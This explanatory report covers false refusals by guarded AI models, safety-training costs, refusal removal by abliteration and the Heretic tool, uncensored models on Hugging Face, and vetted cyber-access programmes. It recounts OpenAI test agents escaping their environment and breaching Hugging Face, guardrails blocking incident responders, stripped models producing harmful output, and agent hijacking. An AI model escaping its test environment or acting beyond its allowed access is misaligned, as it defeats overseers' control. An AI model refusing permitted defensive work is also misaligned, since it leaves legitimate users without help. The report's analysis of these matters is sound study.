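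Many of these refusals come from filters. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same policy code, and blamed the service they used to access the models more than the weights. Jordan, who recorded filter blocks separately, found that a filter stopped a further 17.4 per cent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before Claude Opus 5 could answer them. Anthropic had reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had among the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model on the company's own tests. It says Fable 5.1 itself rarely refuses benign requests, but admits that the filters will still block some "out of an abundance of caution".

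Guarded models refuse some legitimate work, and in some professions they refuse a lot of it. But the refusal rate varies so much between guarded models that having guardrails can't by itself explain it. Some of these refusals also disappear when a company runs an open-weight model itself, without the provider's filter.

### From the "alignment tax" to the "safety tax"

The claim that refusal training damages other abilities, known as the "alignment tax", predates Hermes 4. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, which suggested that safety training might weaken a model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which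 people's ratings of answers steer the training, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model.

That training covers far more than refusals, and an uncensored chat model may well have gone through it too. So Lin and colleagues' result is evidence that training a model to be an assistant can make it perform worse, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline comes from teaching the model to refuse.

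In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of refusal training. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model to reason at length. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times, and tested it before and after. They measured the model's ability with competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and its safety by counting its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

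The researchers tried two sets of safety examples. In DirectRefusal, every example has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a flat refusal. In SafeChain, each example has long reasoning about the request before the response.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
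| s1.1-32B plus DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased everything the model had gained from learning to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

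Huang and colleagues' results for other models make "unavoidable" look too strong. On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science questions from 55.6 to 54.5 per cent, a difference of about two questions, though it also did less for safety, cutting harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. On LIMO32B, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly. Because that loss brought no gain in safety, it looks more like the result of training on unsuitable examples than a tax. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost little accuracy because the SafeChain examples came from a closely related model.

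The DirectRefusal result probably has a similar explanation. Each of its examples shows the model reasoning briefly and then stopping, so training on a thousand of them five times may have taught it to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics. Developers don't have to train models that way. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies work, and they quote DeepSeek as saying that its final stage of training aimed to improve harmlessness and reasoning together.

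Other researchers have reported no loss on some tests. SafeChain reports that training on its data improved accuracy on some of them. Huang and colleagues cite this result but say they could not reproduce it. Later work has mostly looked for ways to reduce the loss. One method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning while the safety training adjusts the rest. Another shortens the reasoning in the safety examples.

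Definitions of the safety tax have changed along with this work. The 2025 survey defines it as something safety training "will inevitably" impose on general performance, and says that even the methods for reducing it leave a slight cost. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper from November, treats it as a quantity that may be zero. Where J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards:

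tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

By this measure, the tax on s1.1-32B was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. *SAVeR²* proposes a method meant to eliminate the tax. The method first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for responses that a program can check.

Refusal training can therefore seriously damage a model's performance if it is badly designed, but well-designed training may lower test scores by only a point or so, or have no detectable effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from giving reasoning models mathematics and science problems, so we can infer little from it about how refusal training affects a model that summarises contracts.

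A more common side effect may be extra caution. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models it examined refused noticeably more harmless requests after safety training. Its own method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A user who gets such a refusal may well say the model has become stupid, even though it can still do the task.

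### Whether removing refusals makes a model better

After their refusals are removed, models generally score about the same or slightly worse on ordinary tests, with no reliable improvement. This would be expected, because removing refusals changes whether a model declines a request but doesn't teach it skills such as mathematics. If careless safety training has overwritten something useful in the weights, removing refusals won't restore it, and only further training on good examples is likely to.

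Nous built its 14B Hermes model on the same base as Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B, which allows a rough comparison. With reasoning on, Hermes refused less, scoring 74.3 on RefusalBench against Qwen's 42.2. If refusals were holding Qwen back, Hermes should also have done better on other tests, but it mostly did not. It scored 55.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 77.5 for Qwen, and 42.5 on coding, against 61.2. The two were roughly level on general knowledge (84.1 against 84.7), and Hermes did slightly better on a test of emotional intelligence.

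Relative to Qwen, Hermes did worst on some of the tests a business might care about. One is IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as how to format its answer. Hermes 4 14B scored 74.8 and Qwen3 14B scored 91.6. The two largest Hermes 4 models also trailed several more restrictive rivals on this test. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't mean a model will reliably keep every reply in the fixed format a company needs. Nous advertises Hermes as easy to steer, and that may well be true when the instruction is to play a character.

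The comparison undercuts the idea that a model with fewer refusals will be more capable as a result. It doesn't show that refusals make a model better at mathematics, because Nous and Alibaba used different data and methods, and any of those differences could explain the gap. DeepSeek's R1 also scored far below Hermes 4 405B on RefusalBench, at 16.7, and beat it on every mathematics, science and coding test in Nous's table, though R1 is also a larger model.

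A model that answers more questions also doesn't necessarily get more of them right. Hermes 4.3 36B is more willing to answer than the older Hermes 4 70B, scoring 72.3 against 59.5 on RefusalBench with reasoning on. But it is less often right about facts, scoring 6.0 against 17.9 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The most likely reason for the lower SimpleQA score is that the new model has about half as many parameters.

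### Counting refusals and mistakes together

A company choosing between two models has to weigh false refusals against mistakes. If a model refuses a fraction r of legitimate requests and answers a fraction a of the rest correctly, its overall success rate is (1 − r) × a.

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A has guardrails and Model B never refuses. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time when it answers but wrongly refuses 8 per cent of requests, so it succeeds on 0.92 × 0.90, or 82.8 per cent. Model B is right 87 per cent of the time, so it succeeds more often even though its answers are less accurate. If a new version of Model A wrongly refused only 2 per cent of requests, it would succeed on 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2 per cent, and outperform Model B. The two models perform equally well when Model A wrongly refuses about 3.3 per cent of requests.

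A company is right to count false refusals as failures, and a model that never falsely refuses can outperform a more accurate one that does. But the uncensored model's advantage depends on how often the guarded model refuses that company's requests. A travel agency might see almost no refusals, while a criminal court might see hundreds.

Real tests can turn on the same arithmetic. *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate an environment in text, ran into Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused 80.2 per cent of its items, and the later Fable 5.1 refused 40.9 per cent. On the items they did answer, the two were almost equally good, scoring 36.8 and 36.6 per cent. If refusals count as failures, Fable 5 falls to about 7 per cent and Fable 5.1 to about 22. Someone who saw only those totals might think the model had become three times as capable, when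 most of the change was in how often it refused. (The two models didn't answer exactly the same items, so the comparison is approximate.)

The success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, a difference that matters to many businesses because the two do different amounts of harm. Out of every 100 requests, the first version of Model A gets 82.8 right, wrongly refuses 8 and gets 9.2 wrong. Model B gets 87 right and 13 wrong, so it gives 4.2 more right answers but also 3.8 more wrong ones. An employee notices a refusal at once and can do the task another way, but may pass a wrong answer on to a customer. If refusals do no harm, Model A is the better choice when a wrong answer does over about 11 per cent more damage than a right one does good.

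Refusals do have a downside, especially when they come late. The biology software company LatchBio found that when Fable 5.1 refused one of the company's data-analysis tasks, it had often already started work, and had typically run four commands. A long automated job that stops halfway can waste more time than a chatbot that declines at the start.

A company can also use both kinds of model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's own apps used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer prompts that Fable 5's filters had flagged. If Model A's refusals go to Model B, and B is right on 87 per cent of those too, the pair succeeds on 82.8 + 0.08 × 87, or about 89.8 per cent of requests, which is better than either model alone. The second model need not be uncensored. Gemma or Qwen, for example, could handle the Swiss court papers that Llama kept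 refusing.

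## Heretic: refusal removal becomes easy, and the dispute over hosting the results

Hartford and Nous Research trained their models to refuse less, which takes data, computing power and skill. People who want an uncensored model can now edit the refusals out of a finished one instead. In 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. When they removed that part, models became much more willing to answer, as Stokel-Walker explained in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Hobbyists turned the finding into a technique called abliteration, which leaves most of the model unchanged. An abliterated model therefore still writes and codes much like the original.

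Abliteration used to require a working knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German programmer, released Heretic, a free program that automates it, in as little as a few minutes according to NPR. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that the work had once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could do it. He can only have meant small models, since the largest open ones won't fit on such a laptop.

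In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice used Heretic to strip the guardrails from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes, Curry reported in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (2026). The altered models then responded to requests for instructions on making a bioweapon, a program that steals payment card details, and fiction about the sexual abuse of children.

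Those three responses are not equally strong evidence of danger. A story about child abuse does harm as soon as a model writes it. Instructions for a weapon must also be correct to do harm, and removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge of biology. Alice sells AI security, so the result suits its business, but Heretic is public and anyone can repeat the test. The test is convincing evidence that a determined owner can undo the refusal training in these models, but much weaker evidence about how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

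### What 10a Labs found on Hugging Face

The most detailed count of models made this way is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, a company that researches threats involving AI. Its staff searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate pages, each holding a model or dataset. GPT-5 then sorted them and discarded 30 per cent as irrelevant.

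The remaining set included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. It also included 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets that GPT-5 classed as malicious. Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but the copying was very uneven. One account, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other people repackaged those about 1,800 times. Without that account's models and their copies, the average falls to about 1.9.

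Making the models and copying them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts published an original model, and 61 per cent of those published only one. Three redistributors produced 52 per cent of the copies, and one of them, mradermacher, which compresses models at the public's request, alone produced 36 per cent. The smallest of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, only about 6 per cent of them uncensored. A redistributor can therefore be a major supplier of uncensored models without being particularly interested in them.

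Heretic sped up the production of uncensored models. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Heretic users were also more likely than people who used fine-tuning to make another model.

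But Heretic doesn't account for the whole increase. It made about 54 per cent of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, Heretic produced about 183 models a month and other methods about 155, still far more than the 89 a month people made before. Some of the 155 may also be Heretic's, because 38 per cent of all the originals have no record of which tool was used. And some people who used Heretic would have made their models another way without it.

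### What people build with the models

To find out how uncensored models are being used, 10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code. It identified 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Chatbots made up 37 per cent of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. A business could plausibly install one of the document programs without noticing which model it uses.

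Dolphin models run 499 of these applications, or 30 per cent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, whose library includes Dolphin, so programmers can add it with very little effort. The instructions for about 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The timing supports that explanation. Programmers published about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began accelerating in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was available. Heretic greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, but programmers had already begun to build more applications with the few that were easiest to install.

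### What the "malicious" label can bear

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An AI classifier made these judgements in a single pass, and no person checked a sample against the originals. 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not measure the classifier's precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) or its recall (the share of items deserving a flag that got one).

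This matters more for some of the findings than for others. Hugging Face records who uploaded a model and when, and people who make uncensored models usually advertise them as uncensored so that others can find them. Those pages are therefore fairly easy to classify, and a few errors couldn't explain an almost fourfold rise in monthly output. However, the rise may be overstated, because a search in 2026 can't find models that their owners deleted in 2024.

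Deciding whether a program is malicious is harder, because the classifier has to infer its author's purpose from the code and description. Suppose the true share of malicious applications is p, the classifier flags a fraction s of them, and it also wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest. The share it reports will be:

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the classifier catches 90 per cent of malicious applications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, a reported 25 per cent means the true figure is about 19 per cent. If it catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent, the true figure is about 34 per cent. These error rates are hypothetical, but the study doesn't rule them out. "Between a fifth and a third" would be a safer reading than "a quarter", though even that assumes the classifier is reasonably good.

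The categories are loose too. "Explicitly malicious" covers programs for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe some lawful erotica. Every other application was classed as ambiguous, which means only that someone could use it for good or ill. There was no harmless category, so even a tool for summarising invoices would have counted as ambiguous. The 75 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of suspicious behaviour.

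The number of applications also doesn't indicate how many people use them. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of seven each, and many are probably one person's weekend project.

### Weidmann's case for unrestricted models

Weidmann called refusal training "censorship" and defended Heretic in interviews in 2026. On December 2, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) that he had died in Bhopal, India, at 41.

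One of his three arguments was that a model is a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use models as they use other tools. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more.

This is close to Hartford's argument from ownership, and it also leaves out the people on whom someone uses the tool. "Answering machine" is also not quite accurate, because uncensored models don't always comply. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Abliteration also removes the refusals but leaves the eager, friendly manner that developers train into a chatbot, so the model may encourage the user, which a search engine returning the same dangerous page would not do. Samuel Hunter, the terrorism researcher who had seen such models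 praise a plan to build a bomb, asked NPR to imagine one leading a user with no other social connection "down a darker path".

Weidmann also told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He meant the big companies that keep their models closed. But Heretic can't change a closed model, because its user doesn't have the weights. It changes open models, which come from many more developers, in several countries, with noticeably different rules. Weidmann's argument is a good reason to want alternatives to ChatGPT and Claude, but it doesn't show that those alternatives should refuse nothing.

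His argument about power is harder to answer. He said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever". A developer can always run its own model without the filters it applies to customers, and a government may be able to get the same access, while everyone else gets the restricted version.

In December, *Journal of Democracy* published a related argument, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), which presents open-weight models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Most activists could use an open model with its refusals intact, so the argument supports removing refusals when they are political. A Chinese dissident whose copy of DeepSeek won't discuss Tiananmen Square has a real use for a program like Heretic, but not for the bomb recipes it also unlocks.

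Unrestricted open models would also leave much of the inequality in place. The best closed models still lead open ones, by less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and large organisations can afford far more computing power. Equal access helps dissidents and small businesses, but it also helps fraudsters, whose victims are rarely powerful.

### Why critics object to publishing the results

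Several critics accept that people will remove refusals and object mainly to mass distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he considers offering the finished product to everybody a different matter.

Heretic makes this objection weaker than it was in 2024. When removing the refusals from a small model takes minutes, a ready-made copy saves criminals and honest researchers very little work, so legitimate research doesn't depend on hosted copies. Hosting matters most for people who would struggle to run even a simple program, and for very large models, which take expensive hardware to alter.

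The large models are also the most worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, but the result fits what government testers found in the earlier GLM-5.2.

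Unrestricted versions of new models appear quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on August 31 a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a model based on it that lacked many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no", as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Customers of such a service don't need Heretic, a powerful computer or a Hugging Face account.

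Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, and points out that whoever releases a model loses control of it (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article). A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later, but can't get them back after releasing them. This matters a lot for a model that can break into computers, but not much for a small one that repeats what is already on the web.

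Even Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for something between a model that its developer controls completely and one with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. That would suit the dissident and the security professionals who, Woodward agrees, have good defensive uses for unrestricted models. Heretic doesn't offer this kind of customisation, because it targets refusals in general.

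### Hugging Face's policy on uncensored models

Much of the dispute is about what Hugging Face will host. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Its rules don't mention such models as a class, but they prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the archived copy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

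The first rule probably allows an ordinary uncensored model, because nobody designed it for break-ins. It is less clear whether the second rule does. An uncensored model will write malicious code on request, but so will some models with their guardrails in place, as the American tests of GLM-5.2 showed. If Hugging Face applied this rule to everything a model could do, it would have to remove many mainstream models, so in practice it has to consider what a model is for.

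Another, stricter clause requires users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material before they upload it, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which elsewhere describes this as a duty on Australian users. It is hard to see how someone who has just removed a model's refusals could claim to have done this. The Financial Times and Alice got stories about child abuse from such models. Thousands of these models remain on the site, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat the clause as a ban on them.

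Stokel-Walker found that the company also applies its rules on hacking unevenly. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker claimed that this model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. A different account was offering a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", and said that the model had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in tests.

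Offensive security can be lawful work, since companies pay testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that a model breaks the rules. But a page that advertises working ransomware comes very close to the policy's wording about generating malicious code. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have reviewed the others and found them acceptable, or it may not have reviewed them at all.

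Neglect is at least plausible, because Hugging Face has left up clearer violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which the site's policy forbids. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that it has reserved the right to moderate material outside its listed categories.

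A model is harder to moderate than a photo because nobody can tell what its owner intends by looking at its weights, which are billions of numbers. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that judging the risks of models takes "in-depth analysis", even more than judging static content does. GitHub, which hosts Heretic, judges AI tools in context, including how their makers configure and market them. A test based on marketing is practical, but an uploader can pass it by rewriting the description without changing the weights. The test still helps, since a criminal is less likely to find a model whose page doesn't advertise its use.

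Hugging Face moderates unevenly, so a company choosing a model can't assume that anyone there has approved it just because the site hosts it.

### Why the copies remain

When Hugging Face deletes a model's page, it stops further downloads from that page. Anyone who has already downloaded the weights still has a complete model that runs without contacting the page. Other people may also have published compressed versions under their own Hugging Face accounts or on Ollama, which Hugging Face doesn't control.

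For example, the account Triangle104 had published 936 of the copies in the 10a Labs study, which selected them largely for words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. 10a Labs says that copies continue to circulate but doesn't say how many. An average of 2.4 copies per model doesn't mean that every model was copied, so an obscure model that nobody repackaged may no longer be available once it is taken down.

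Removals would be most effective against the big redistributors. Those 936 copies, 11 per cent of all the copies in the study, disappeared along with a single account, while 61 per cent of the people who make uncensored models have published only one each. 10a Labs likewise calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply. But removing these accounts would also disrupt lawful work, since they convert ordinary models too. The biggest of them exists because people ask for its services, so someone else would probably start taking the requests.

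Models removed from one website have also remained available on others. When the image-model site Civitai changed its rules in 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) identified a copy of an infected model that was still live on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. NPR reported that Weidmann was working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models.

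Deleting a model can hurt honest buyers, because the original page is often the only place where the maker explains what they changed and which base model they used. Surviving copies run just as well, but their provenance is much harder to check once that page is gone.

### Nvidia's planned purchase

On September 3, 2026, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) and put the number of models on the site at more than 3 million. The uncensored models that 10a Labs identified would be about 0.4 per cent of that total. Stokel-Walker's article refers to the purchase as complete, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that regulators had yet to clear it.

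The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would give it control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. These questions are about competition, not whether Hugging Face should host models without refusals.

Huang's promises don't settle that either. He said that Hugging Face would stay open and support open models "from every model builder". Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, lists one that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose. Taken literally, that would protect both Heretic's output and the malware generators. Hugging Face's policy already allows less than that, and Huang didn't mention changing it in his announcement.

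## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: guardrails that stopped the defenders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not intended this. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (keys and passwords that give access to other systems). In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

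Hugging Face's response got even more attention than the breach, according to Fortune (2026). When the company's security team asked leading commercial models to help investigate, guardrails blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

### The blocked investigation

The team wanted language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending the models large volumes of genuine attack commands and malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked this material because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

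The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it inside the company, which would have been an advantage even if the commercial models' guardrails had allowed the analysis. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI was one of the obvious companies to send the logs to.

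Hugging Face didn't name the providers or say how many requests failed. The word "blocked" suggests filters around the models more than refusals by the models themselves, but the company didn't say which. Its account is plausible because researchers had already measured false refusals of defensive security work. On July 28, Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a technical timeline of the attack, which Willison (2026) recommended as a crash course in modern security. He was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had escaped the test environment.

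Giving an attacker's data to a model is risky because the data may contain instructions for whatever model reads it. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 against this kind of attack, called agent hijacking, using emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. When CAISI's software kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American models.

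Few companies could copy Hugging Face's solution quickly. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so even at eight bits per weight it takes up about 753 gigabytes, nearly twelve times as much as the largest Gemma 4 model in its original form. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a firm with little hardware could use a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines would run GLM-5.2 well enough. A firm can also rent a server, but then it has to send the logs off its premises.

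Hugging Face benefits from this account because its business depends on open models, but its advice was modest. It told defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Andrew Ng's argument for open models

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew a much broader conclusion in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026): the breach was a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier "and thus increase safety". A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had failed to help the victim, and an open model had helped. Ng complained that a few leading laboratories nonetheless describe open models as a danger and their own guarded models as the defence.

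Ng would still have models refuse to give detailed directions for harming oneself or others, or to help with clearly criminal acts. Beyond that, he would put more effort into responsible use, because there is a limit to how safe anyone can make a tool such as a hammer.

A filter that followed his exception for clearly criminal acts could still block a log of a break-in, because the log is full of such acts. GLM-5.2 comes fairly close to Ng's rule. In CAISI's tests, it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused technical exploit tasks that didn't state one. A model like that is as useful to an attacker who doesn't mention their purpose as it is to an investigator.

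Ng also quotes the technology investor David Sacks, who sees "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". The strength of this argument depends on the task. If anyone can download a model that reads attack logs well, blocking that work in a commercial model inconveniences defenders and protects almost nobody. But the newest closed models can do things that open ones can't yet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Guardrails on the newest capabilities can therefore delay attackers by several months, giving defenders time for repairs.

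### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Earlier evaluations support Hugging Face's account that GLM-5.2 is useful to defenders. In June, before the breach, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that in evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, the model had matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws in software. Attackers also want models that can find flaws, and they can download the same weights.

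One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face published an account of how an open model helped it, but criminals rarely publish such accounts, so successes in defence are easier to find. To work out the net effect, a researcher would need to know how often each side uses open models and how much worse each would do with the next best tool.

The attack itself doesn't settle the argument over guardrails either. It shows that a closed model can do damage when its developer loses control of a test, but not how many customers the guardrails on closed models have stopped from attacking someone.

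Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, considers this overstated. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue could be right about some victims and Papadatos about others. Hugging Face has its own security team and ample computing power, so it could start using a new model within days. A hospital may wait months for a supplier to patch its equipment, even after a model has identified the flaw.

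### Access programmes for vetted defenders

Another reply to Ng is that companies can relax guardrails for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI was already doing this before the breach. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and that April *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Hugging Face didn't say whether it had applied. Its experience shows how guardrails affected an investigator with ordinary access, but we can't tell from it whether special access would have helped.

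These programmes had grown by late 2026. OpenAI's is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | What it is for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals with paid access |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing offensive tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
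| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users, with US government involvement in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | Organisations, and individuals on eligible paid plans |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised test attacks and exploit research, with specialised models | Organisations only |

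Hugging Face's log analysis would fall under Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is longer than Hugging Face's analysis took, and OpenAI doesn't promise approval. A company therefore has to join before it needs help, just as a company that prefers an open model has to set one up in advance.

Approved users can still be blocked. Anthropic warns that members may see permitted work refused. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several models but leaves the standard safeguards on its newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

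OpenAI's own test results suggest that Daybreak Blue, its lower access tier, may change very little for some kinds of work. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent of a set of defenders' requests under ordinary access and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0 per cent. The requests involved analysing code and finding vulnerabilities, and the 1.5 per cent figure suggests that OpenAI picked difficult ones. Sol might comply with far more requests for ordinary log analysis under Blue.

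The programmes also don't give defenders the privacy that Hugging Face got from running its own model. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention by default. These conditions are reasonable, because a provider that has relaxed its guardrails needs some way to notice a member who turns out to be a criminal. But they rule out the programmes for a company that must keep attack logs, or the customer details in them, on its premises.

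Other defenders can't qualify for access, or can't qualify for as much as they need. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic checks individual applicants' government identity documents, and OpenAI requires them to own a physical security key. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may also turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it works in, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A security firm needs separate approval before it can use its access on a client's behalf. OpenAI bars customer work under ordinary Daybreak access and sends such firms to a partner programme.

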